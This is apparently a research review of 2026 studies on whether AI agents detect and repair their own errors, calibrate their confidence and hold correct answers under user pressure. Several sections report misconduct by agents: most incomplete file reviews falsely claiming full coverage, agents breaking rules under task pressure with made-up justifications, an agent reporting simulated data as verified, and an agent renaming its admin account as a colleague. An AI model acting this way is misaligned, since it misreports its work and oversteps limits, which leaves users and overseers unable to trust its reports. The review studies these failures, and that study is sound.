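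In one task, the agent had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in Coq, a language whose compiler checks proofs, and then compile the file. GLM-5.2 wrote a full proof as its first solution, but the compiler rejected a line. The model worked out that it had applied an assumption in the wrong direction, rewrote the line, and compiled the file without errors. The first version failed the official tests and the last version passed them, so this trajectory counts as a wrong first solution with a detected error and a successful repair.

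The labels contain some noise. On 20 trajectories with human-reviewed labels, the individual judges agreed with those labels 77% to 87% of the time.

### Detection and repair

The averages below give each of the ten models equal weight:

| Measure | What it is a share of | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification trigger rate | First solutions that the agent goes on to check | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
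| Verification outcome rate | Checks that give a usable result | 99.36% | 98.78–100% |
| Error detection rate | Wrong first solutions whose check exposes an error | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
| Error-signal precision | Exposed errors where the first solution really is wrong | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
| Correct pass rate | Right first solutions that pass the check | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
| Verification pass reliability | Passed checks where the first solution really is right | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
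| Repair rate | Detected errors that end in a right final solution | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

Agents nearly always checked their work, and when a check flagged an error, there usually was one. But the checks missed almost four in ten wrong solutions, and agents repaired only about half of the errors the checks caught. A first solution that passed its check was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

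The stronger models had lower detection rates. GPT-5.5 detected 49.6% of its wrong first solutions, while Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of the ten, detected 69.8%. All six Qwen models had higher detection rates than the other four models, which solved far more tasks. This is probably because a weak model makes many obvious mistakes that any test run would reveal, while a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtler. The stronger models had higher repair rates, at 75.5% for GPT-5.5 compared with 23.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. Repair rate and final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 across the ten models, though a model that is good at terminal tasks will naturally be good at both solving them and fixing wrong solutions.

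Agents may never have noticed some of the errors they left unrepaired. The judges counted an error as exposed whenever a command's output contradicted the task, even if the agent initially overlooked it. Agents could therefore have noticed fewer than 61.43% of the errors in their first round of checks.

Even so, the agents' work after their first solutions raised average accuracy from 31.93% to 57.34%, and every model gained at least 14.6 percentage points. The agents recovered about 37% of their wrong first solutions, by the net recovery formula used earlier for maths problems. Every model in *First Try Matters* recovered less than 10% on the 2024 AIME. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the agents check their work, because a first solution in a terminal is often a program that the agent hasn't run yet, so ordinary debugging counts as recovery.

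The detection and repair rates account for only part of the gain, about 18.5 points. We get this figure by multiplying each model's share of wrong first solutions by its two rates and averaging the results. The rates cover only the first round of checks, and agents probably corrected some errors later that this round had missed. Some solutions that worked in the original run may also have failed when replayed, which would make the first solutions look worse than they were.

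### What a passed check is worth

How much we should trust a passed check depends on how often first solutions are right to begin with. Bayes' rule gives the relationship:

P(right | passed) = *cp* / [*cp* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the share of first solutions that are right, *c* is the correct pass rate and *d* is the error detection rate. Using 1 − *d* assumes that every undetected error was passed, which is nearly true because so few checks were unusable. With the average rates of *c* = 0.9025 and *d* = 0.6143, and the reported initial accuracy of *p* = 0.3193, the fraction is 0.288 / (0.288 + 0.263), or 52%.

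The table repeats this calculation for other values of *p* and gives the corresponding figure for exposed errors. All these numbers are calculations from the averages, not results in the paper.

| First solutions that are right | Passed checks where the solution is right | Exposed errors where the solution is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 31.9% | 52% | 93% |
| 50% | 70% | 86% |
| 90% | 95% | 41% |

We can check the calculation by working backwards from the pass reliability of 51.52%. This implies that 31.2% of first solutions were right, close to the 31.93% that Luo and colleagues report. We wouldn't expect an exact match, because applying the formula to averages doesn't necessarily give the average of the ten separate results.

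A passed check multiplies the odds that a solution is right by 0.9025/0.3857, or about 2.3, regardless of *p*. The 95% in the last row therefore comes mostly from the agent's initial accuracy, since 90% of its solutions would be right before any checking. Reported errors would also be much less reliable on easy tasks, where more than half would be false alarms, and an agent that tried to fix them could break working solutions.

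The last two rows are illustrations rather than predictions, because the detection and pass rates would probably change on easier tasks. Still, the same checking habit could look trustworthy on a benchmark a model has nearly mastered and close to worthless on a harder one.

### Whether the scaffold prompts the checking

All ten models used Terminus-2, a fairly simple scaffold in which the agent writes an analysis, a plan and commands at each turn. According to the paper's appendix, the scaffold's base prompt never tells the model to verify a finished solution, run tests or inspect its files. The researchers take this as evidence that the checking comes from the models rather than the prompt.

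That is plausible, but 99.53% may still overstate the habit. Under the judges' instructions, "confirmation prompts by themselves" do not count as checks, which suggests that the scaffold may sometimes prompt an agent to confirm that it has finished. Such a prompt could lead the agent to review its work again, even if the prompt doesn't mention tests. Luo and colleagues did not repeat the diagnosis with a different scaffold, which they acknowledge could change how often agents check.

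The task can also require the check. In the Coq example, compiling the proof was part of the assignment, so GLM-5.2 would have had to do it whether or not it tends to check its work. The threshold for a check was also low, since listing a directory to confirm that a file existed was enough, even if the agent never tested the file's contents.

The near-universal checking is consistent with Rodionov and colleagues' finding that surrounding text makes reasoning models check less. They measured how much a model checked, while the trigger rate measures only whether it checked at all. An agent could become far less thorough as its context filled up and still have a trigger rate of 100%. The terminal study shows that starting a check and checking effectively are different abilities, since GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked every first solution they produced but missed about half of the wrong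 ones.

### Wrong results without an error message

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, examined what happens when a tool returns something wrong without any sign of an error, unlike a compiler that rejects a proof. The experiment used 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated tools for jobs such as booking travel and trading shares. In each faulty run, one tool call went wrong.

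In the "loud" failures, the tool timed out, became unavailable or rejected a renamed parameter, and the agent received an error message. In the "quiet" failures, the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item. A judge model read what the agent wrote next and classified whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge had no information about which runs contained a fault.

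Agents reacted to 91.3% of loud failures and 58.8% of quiet ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked, so some apparent detections of quiet failures may reflect a general tendency to report problems. On the other hand, no agent could catch every quiet failure. A fuel level above the tank's capacity is obviously wrong, but an agent may have seen nothing that contradicts a slightly altered share price.

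Agents detected the three kinds of loud failure at almost identical rates, although the failures called for quite different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message rather than to the content of the result. This could also explain many of the missed errors in the terminal study, where a program can run without an error message and still do the wrong thing.

Reasoning did not help in a comparison of three pairs of related models. The reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both versions were about equally likely to finish in the same state as in a run without faults. I put little weight on the difference in noticing, because a reasoning model that spotted a fault but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it. The models were also fairly old (Claude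 Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3), and each could use only 2,048 tokens for reasoning.

Telling agents to check made no difference either. For the Claude pair, Kraishan added an instruction to check after every call whether the result was what the agent expected, and detection of quiet failures went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

The quiet failures had surprisingly little effect on the final state of the simulated environment. Runs with a quiet failure ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. But this measure would miss a wrong number that an agent only passes on to the user, because doing so doesn't change the environment.

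### Reviews that did not happen

Users often have to rely on an agent's own account of what it checked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared such accounts with the record of what the agents did. Twelve models reviewed collections of files in five scenarios, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. Every collection fitted within the models' context windows, and the prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews.

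The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the final report was misleading because it falsely claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim of full coverage but often didn't mention the gap.

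Each scenario also contained between one and four planted defects, which allowed the researchers to see what the unread files cost:

| Coverage and what the agent reported | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread but claimed full coverage | 35.9% | 58.2% |

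Agents that admitted the gap in their coverage missed the most defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to find. Admitting the gap still helps the user, who then knows that more work is needed. Whether an agent found a defect depended mainly on whether it had read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all of those lines and 1.8% when they hadn't.

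Smyth and colleagues also required six Claude and GPT models to delegate parts of the review to subagents, which are additional agents that the main agent starts and directs. Complete reviews became more common, but when a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

The researchers suggest, but did not test, that training may reward reports that sound complete because the grader often can't tell whether the work was done. OpenAI has given a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and trained against them by rewarding honest admissions on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

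These rates probably don't apply to agent work in general. The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and made the collections large and interconnected because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. But the basic comparison is hard to dispute, since the record shows which files the agent opened. An agent's statement that it checked its work is therefore weak evidence that it did, at least for long and tedious reviews.

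### Checking actions against rules

Agents also need to check whether an action is allowed, and the difficulty may be in how they act on the result. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) study tasks in which nobody asks the agent to break a rule, but following the rules makes the goal hard or impossible to reach. They call this conflict "agentic pressure". It can come from a shortage of time or money, tools that keep failing, or a user who stresses how much is at stake.

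A preliminary experiment used TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips within a budget and other constraints. One version extended the task beyond 50 steps, and another added random tool errors. Both changes made agents violate more constraints. Violations increased more for the user's explicit constraints than for common-sense ones, so an itinerary could look reasonable and still break the user's rules.

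This result alone doesn't establish that pressure was the cause. An agent may lose track of a requirement over 50 steps, much as other text can disrupt reasoning on a single problem. The main experiments create a more direct conflict. In one example, a policy forbids flights, but the user needs to arrive by a deadline that only a flight could meet. Some tasks have no acceptable solution, so the agent should decline them.

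Jiang and Tang report that agents under pressure broke rules to complete the task, and that stronger reasoning made this worse because the models constructed justifications for breaking them. If that is right, an agent can recognise that its plan breaks a rule and proceed anyway, so more checking would do little to prevent violations. Ren and colleagues saw something similar with harmful requests.

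The justifications are weaker evidence about why the agents broke the rules because, as Jiang and Tang point out, a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision. An agent may have decided to break the rule first and written the justification afterward, in which case better reasoning might only make the excuse more fluent.

### Unused evidence in failed runs

Researchers can find where checking breaks down over a whole task by working backwards from a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) begins with an agent that worked in a simulated software company and had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then waited 81 turns for a reply. Evidence of the mistake had appeared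 twice in its observations, but the agent never acted on it.

The researchers then had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. For each run, Claude identified the earliest fault that led to the failure and looked for anything in the record that contradicted the mistaken belief or action. The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, or 72%, contradicting evidence appeared before the failure became visible, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One such agent, assigned to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

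These figures don't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general, because the sample contains only failed runs. If an agent noticed a contradiction and recovered, its run would usually have succeeded and been left out. The same limitation applies to the finding that no response fully removed the original error. The way the responses failed is more informative. Agents often noticed they were stuck in a loop and changed their next action, but they kept the mistaken belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

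Wang and colleagues have no human annotations of the same kind as Claude's, but they compared its choice of the earliest fault with existing human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 runs. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of the runs. When they differed, Claude more often chose the earlier step, which is reasonable because a wrong assumption can enter the plan well before an agent acts on it.

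Some failures had little to do with the agents' judgement. A text search of the original data found that a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs by one system. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The existing labels attributed 21 of those 25 failures to another agent, usually the one that browsed the web.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) classified failures on a larger scale, using more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 and Claude models. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The researchers measured a task's length by the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so an agent's wasted steps didn't make a task count as longer. As tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, became the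 main kinds of failure.

Several of their examples involve a failed check, although none of their seven categories is specifically for these. In one example, a command fails because the agent lacks permission, and the agent continues as if it had worked. In another, an agent keeps using old column names because it never rechecks the database after its structure changes. Classifying these as planning errors, false assumptions or failures to check is partly a matter of judgement, and people who labelled 40 of the trajectories agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

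## Whether an agent's confidence tracks its success

An agent that misses its own mistakes could still be useful if its confidence were low on the tasks it failed, because a person could then review only the low-confidence tasks. Researchers can measure confidence by asking the model for a number, reading the probabilities it gave to the tokens it wrote, or running the task several times and measuring how much the runs agree.

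Each method has a drawback that grows with the length of the task, as Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, point out. Most frontier models don't consistently provide token probabilities. Repeating a long task costs far more than repeating a one-line answer. Stated confidence is cheap and always available, but it has little theory behind it, and Oh and colleagues expect it to become inflated as an agent's context fills up. (Irrelevant text already raised stated confidence on single problems.)

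### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It states 90% confidence on five of them and succeeds on four, then states 60% on the other five and succeeds on two. The two groups are the same size, so the agent's expected calibration error is:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

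Brier = (1/*n*) × sum of (*c<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*)²

For the ten tasks, this is (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.225. Lower is better, and an agent that always states 50% scores 0.25 however many tasks it completes.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The success has the higher score in 12 pairs, the same score in 10 and the lower score in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71.

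If the agent had instead stated 60% confidence on every task, it would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, because it succeeds on 60% of the tasks. Its Brier score would be 0.24. Its AUROC would be 0.5, so its confidence would not help in choosing which tasks to review.

### Ten steps at 95%

An agent can also be well calibrated about each step of a task but badly calibrated about the whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and one failed step ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the agent completes 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, of such tasks. If the same 5% of attempts go wrong at every step, it completes 95%. If no attempt contains more than one error, it completes only 50%. A confidence of 95% at each step is well calibrated in all three cases.

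*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration separately for each step and for the whole task. Let *c<sub>t</sub>* be the confidence in step *t*, and let *Y<sub>t</sub>* be 1 if that step succeeds. Let *R̂*(*h<sub>t</sub>*) be the estimated chance that the whole task will succeed, given the history *h<sub>t</sub>* up to step *t*, and let *Y* be 1 if the task succeeds.

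Step-level calibration: Pr(*Y<sub>t</sub>* = 1 | *c<sub>t</sub>* = *p*) = *p*, for every *p*

Trajectory-level calibration: Pr(*Y* = 1 | *R̂*(*h<sub>t</sub>*) = *r*) = *r*, for every *r* and at each *t* separately

The last condition matters because an agent could be underconfident early in its tasks and overconfident late, and the two errors could cancel if researchers pooled all the steps. Other definitions are less strict. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) requires one score for the completed trajectory to match the success rate. Oh and colleagues require only that more successful trajectories have lower uncertainty on average, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration.

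For two steps with success rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the gap between the step rates and the task rate depends on the correlation *ρ* between the outcomes:

Pr(both succeed) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ* √[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)]

If two steps each have a 95% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 90.25% if their outcomes are unrelated and 95% if they always match. For longer tasks, the chance that every step succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Researchers can estimate those chances from past runs, but few runs of a long task get far without an error, so the estimates for late steps are based on little data.

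Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In both models they tested, a step was more likely to succeed if the earlier ones had. After the first few steps, multiplying the separate success rates gave too low an estimate of the chance that every step so far had succeeded. In chains of linked questions, only one of four conditions showed a positive correlation, which was small and barely distinguishable from zero. Positive correlation makes the product too low, so it can't explain an agent's overconfidence about a whole task. The agent's confidence in the individual steps would have to be too high.

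Multiplying the step rates also assumes that no later step can undo an error. In the terminal study by Luo and colleagues, agents repaired about half of the errors their checks exposed, which is another reason the product would be too low.

### Predicting which runs succeed

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested confidence methods built for single answers on 478 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard and τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline, retail and telecom requests from a simulated customer. Each of five models attempted every task once with as little randomness as possible, and the researchers tried to predict whether that attempt succeeded. They used three further attempts with more randomness to measure agreement.

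| Source of the confidence score | Extra runs | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the agent's actions | 0 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| The model's own assessment of the transcript | 0 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Agreement between final messages | 3 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Agreement between the kinds of action taken | 3 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Agreement between outcomes, labelled by a judge model | 3 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

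The averages overstate how well some methods would work in practice, because Bouchard and Chauhan used the best variant of each method for each model and dataset, and someone deploying an agent wouldn't know that variant in advance. This favors methods based on token probabilities, which had many variants, over the judge, which had only one.

Token probabilities transferred worst, because a trajectory has many turns and no way of combining their probabilities worked everywhere. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, averaging the probabilities over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using only the first turn gave 0.23, meaning that failures usually had higher first-turn confidence than successes. Of 240 combinations of model, dataset and scoring rule, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5. Many of those could be noise, but in 21 the whole 95% interval was below 0.5. We would expect about six such cases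 if the scores carried no information.

Oh and colleagues' general formula helps explain why these scores miss so much. It splits the uncertainty *U* of a trajectory into parts:

*U*(trajectory) = *U*(task and first request) + sum over turns of [*U*(action) + *U*(observation)]

An agent's token probabilities measure only its uncertainty about its own actions, not about the observations that tools or users send back. They can therefore be high throughout a run in which a database returns stale records. They can also be low for harmless reasons, such as when several next moves are equally good.

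Agreement between runs has a different weakness, which is that an agent that makes the same mistake every time looks reliable. On the telecom tasks, gpt-4o-mini succeeded only 11% of the time, so the judge was mostly comparing one failure with another, and its AUROC was 0.34. Agreement on the first action was nearly useless on τ²-bench, where agents usually begin by writing to the customer. When Bouchard and Chauhan kept gpt-4o-mini's airline transcripts fixed and resampled only its next action, the AUROC was 0.59 at best. Complete extra runs did better, which is consistent with much of the uncertainty coming from how a task unfolds.

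Of the methods that need little compute, the model's own assessment worked best, though its performance varied a lot between tasks. One version uses the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether it succeeded. Its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.85 on the function-calling tasks and between 0.23 and 0.66 on the airline tasks. There were only 50 airline tasks, so each airline figure is very uncertain.

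Other studies also found that agents' confidence predicted success poorly. Oh and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on the retail and telecom tasks. AUROCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.69 for stated confidence and from 0.47 to 0.66 for scores based on token probabilities. Lin and colleagues measured four models' calibration at checkpoints during tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling the checkpoints also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the tasks, a problem the paper's definition of trajectory calibration guards against.

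### Confidence after searching and after running code

What a tool returns can change an agent's confidence as well as its answer. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct a search tool for factual questions and a code interpreter for maths. They compared the model without tools, with tools it was merely prompted to use, and with tools it had learned to use through reinforcement learning. The table shows its average confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three settings:

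| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA, search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024, code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| MATH-500, code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Using search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not, whereas a faulty program often returns an error message. Kraishan's agents likewise noticed failures that produced an error message much more often than wrong values that looked plausible.

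The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because the model searched only for facts and ran code only for maths. The effect might differ if it used code to query a database of facts. Even with code, its confidence in wrong answers was close to 90%, so the result supports little more than calling the model "less overconfident".

Xuan and colleagues then added calibration to the training reward. The simplest version starts with 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that number and the model's stated confidence. An answer given with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, so the model can score reasonably well by giving wrong answers with low confidence. On Natural Questions, this reward cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.53 to 0.09, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

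A revised reward gave every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. With this reward, accuracy was 45.5% and the ECE was 0.30. Calibration also improved on an unfamiliar set of factual questions, where the ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.19, and when live web search replaced the fixed copy of Wikipedia used in training. The same approach with a code interpreter reduced the ECE on the 2024 AIME only from 0.69 to 0.57. All the models had 3 to 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

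### Moving a calibrator to new tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate calibrator, without retraining the agent, to predict success from a finished trajectory. It uses 48 features of the token probabilities, such as how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, and its level at the start and end. A logistic regression combines these into one probability of success. The figures below are for a second version that keeps only the most useful features.

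On GPQA, the science test, the agent's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.45 and an AUROC of 0.59. The calibrator improved these to 0.10 and 0.71. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it lowered the ECE from 0.66 to 0.03 but raised the AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.64. The calibrator therefore seems mainly to have learned that the agent usually fails on this exam, and was not much better than the agent's stated confidence at distinguishing successes from failures.

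Zhang and colleagues also trained calibrators on one dataset and applied them unchanged to another. Each cell compares a calibrator trained on the test dataset itself with the transferred one:

| Trained on | Applied to | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.082 → 0.070 | 0.729 → 0.732 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.102 → 0.304 | 0.706 → 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.055 → 0.028 | 0.665 → 0.689 |
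| MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | 0.048 → 0.081 | 0.816 → 0.792 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.031 → 0.504 | 0.644 → 0.645 |

Calibrators transferred well between two sets of factual questions but not from factual questions to GPQA. In the last row, the transferred calibrator ranked the runs as well as the native one did, but its confidence estimates were far too high or too low for all of them. The researchers attribute this to differences between multiple-choice and open-ended reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that success is much rarer on Humanity's Last Exam, and the calibrator kept the success rate it had learned on MMLU-Pro. If so, a modest number of graded tasks from the new setting might correct the error.

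A calibrator trained on seven datasets did better on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, than one trained on any single domain. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.118, slightly lower than the 0.142 of a calibrator trained on GAIA itself. But its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 for always predicting 50%. The method also improved calibration for each of six models on SimpleQA, so it isn't tied to one model, but this doesn't show that a calibrator fitted to one model would work for another.

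### Asking, looking something up, deferring or proceeding

Even an agent that estimates its chance of failure well can't tell from that estimate alone what to do about it. In an example from Oh and colleagues, an agent booking a flight might be unsure because the customer hasn't mentioned a budget, or because it hasn't yet looked at the available flights. Asking the customer resolves the first doubt and querying the database resolves the second, but the agent's confidence score could be the same in both cases.

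Lin and colleagues propose that an agent's response should depend on why it is uncertain. If the request is ambiguous, the agent should ask for clarification. If it lacks knowledge, it should look something up or defer to someone else. If a tool is unreliable, it should repeat the query or check the answer against another source. If an earlier mistake has spread, it should return to an earlier state or make a new plan, since more information about the current step won't help.

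The stakes matter too. Lin and colleagues adopt a measure called intervention advantage, which is the expected benefit of intervening at a given point compared with continuing:

*A*(*h<sub>t</sub>*) = E[*U* | intervene, *h<sub>t</sub>*] − E[*U* | continue, *h<sub>t</sub>*]

Here *U* is the value of the result (not uncertainty, as in the earlier formula). Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of opening the wrong file, which would lose 2 units of value. Asking the user would always prevent the mistake but would lose 1 unit. Since asking prevents an expected loss of only 0.2 units, the agent should proceed without asking. If the agent has the same 10% chance of emailing the wrong person, which would lose 100 units, asking prevents an expected loss of 10 units, so the agent should ask. A fixed rule such as "ask below 85% confidence" would make the agent proceed in both cases.

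Estimating this advantage is harder than estimating the chance of failure, because it requires knowing what would have happened after the other choice. Bouchard and Chauhan scored only completed runs, so their results don't show whether an agent would have succeeded more often if it had stopped to ask when its confidence was low.

### Holding an answer against the user

Deferring to a user who is wrong can also be a mistake. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) studied when models give in to users. They asked a question neutrally, then had the user push a particular answer for three more turns. The study covered 200 items, eight models with reasoning switched off, and 13 styles of pressure, including appeals to authority and displays of despair. The main measure was how often a model endorsed the pushed answer in its last reply, excluding conversations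 where it had endorsed that answer before any pressure.

How often models adopted a wrong answer under pressure depended most on how hard the answer was to check. On simple factual questions, they adopted it in 1.3% of conversations. For logic puzzles, the researchers calculated the smallest number of clues needed to rule out the pushed answer. Models adopted it 6.4% of the time when one clue was enough and 48.0% when it took 12 or 16. The style of pressure hardly mattered, though plain repetition worked slightly better than fallacies or emotional appeals.

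Most of these models rarely gave up an answer they could have worked out themselves. On the harder puzzles, they gave in 3.5% of the time when they could usually solve the puzzle, and 35.5% of the time when they couldn't. Deferring to a confident user isn't absurd for a model with no answer of its own, but admitting that it has none would be better.

The researchers then reran Claude-Sonnet-5 and GPT-5.6-Luna with maximum reasoning. On the harder puzzles, Claude-Sonnet-5 had adopted the answer the user pushed 19.2% of the time and GPT-5.6-Luna 12.5%, and both rates fell to zero. Neither model adopted a pushed answer in any of the 1,196 conversations about puzzles or equations. The models could now solve the problems. Before the user pushed back, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 98.1% of the harder puzzles, up from 24.4%.

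The figure for Claude-Sonnet-5 somewhat exaggerates the change. The researchers left out some of its replies on 14 items, mostly the largest, because they exceeded the 64,000-token limit. In conversations observed at both settings, adoption fell by 7.8 points. Reasoning had much less effect where there was nothing to check. When the user pushed a personal choice, GPT-5.6-Luna endorsed it about 90% of the time at either setting, while Claude-Sonnet-5's rate fell from 44.2% to 25.2%.

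Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, found reasoning models much less steady. They asked nine models 700 multiple-choice questions, then challenged each correct answer for eight rounds with messages such as "Are you sure?" or a wrong suggestion. Claude 4.5 abandoned 52% of its correct answers at least once (347 of 664) and DeepSeek-R1 abandoned 40%, but GPT-OSS-120B abandoned only 5%.

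The contrast comes partly from what the studies measured. Li and colleagues counted any change during eight rounds, and models often changed back. Yang's study used the last reply, so it is fairer to compare it with Li's final answers, of which at least 78 of Claude 4.5's, or 12%, were wrong. Many of Li's questions also tested knowledge, common sense or popular misconceptions, which a model can't settle by working through clues. The difference in questions can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Yang's study held on to simple facts even without reasoning.

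Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning gives real but incomplete protection, since eight of the nine models were more consistent than GPT-4o, an older chat model. But their measure of consistency gives more weight to early rounds, and R1 (89.9%) and Claude 4.5 (86.3%) had lower average accuracy over all the rounds than GPT-4o (91.3%). Comparing different models also can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Yang and colleagues provide better evidence by changing the reasoning setting within the same model, but they did this for only two models.

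Li and colleagues inserted confidence scores into the conversation to test whether knowing which answers were shaky might help a model stick to its correct ones. The scores made no useful difference. GPT-5.1's average accuracy was 98.5% without them, 98.3% with them and 98.9% with random numbers in their place. With so little room for improvement, I wouldn't read much into the slightly higher accuracy with random numbers.

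The confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.57. They also clustered around 93.5%, which the researchers interpret as overconfidence caused by long reasoning. The scoring formula is probably part of the reason the scores are so high. It takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities in "The correct answer: X", and the first four tokens are nearly certain. A model that gave its chosen letter a probability of only 50% would still score 0.5<sup>1/5</sup>, or 87%. This would inflate the scores without changing their order much, so it doesn't explain the low AUROC.

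## Why scores on isolated problems can overstate reliability

A benchmark score of 90% usually means that a model solved 90% of a fixed set of problems with one prompt, one scaffold and one effort setting (which controls how much the model reasons before it answers). Expecting the same success rate on a user's own tasks assumes that surrounding text makes no difference, but for many models it does. It also assumes that those tasks are about as long as the benchmark's, although an agent may need dozens of steps that each depend on the ones before, and that the product runs the model with a similar effort setting and scaffold. Even if all of this holds, 90% is an average, so it doesn't show whether the model would solve the same task on a second attempt.

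### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, and that the agent catches and repairs a fraction *c* of its errors before they do any damage. This fraction is the error detection rate multiplied by the repair rate. A step ends well if it was right from the start, or if it was wrong and the agent repaired it, which has a probability of *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*. If the steps are independent and one unrepaired error ruins the task, then for a task of *H* steps:

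P(success) = [*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*]<sup>*H*</sup>

The table applies this to an agent that gets 98% of its steps right before checking:

| Errors caught and repaired | Steps that end well | 10-step tasks | 50-step tasks | 100-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 30% | 98.6% | 87% | 49% | 24% |
| 80% | 99.6% | 96% | 82% | 67% |

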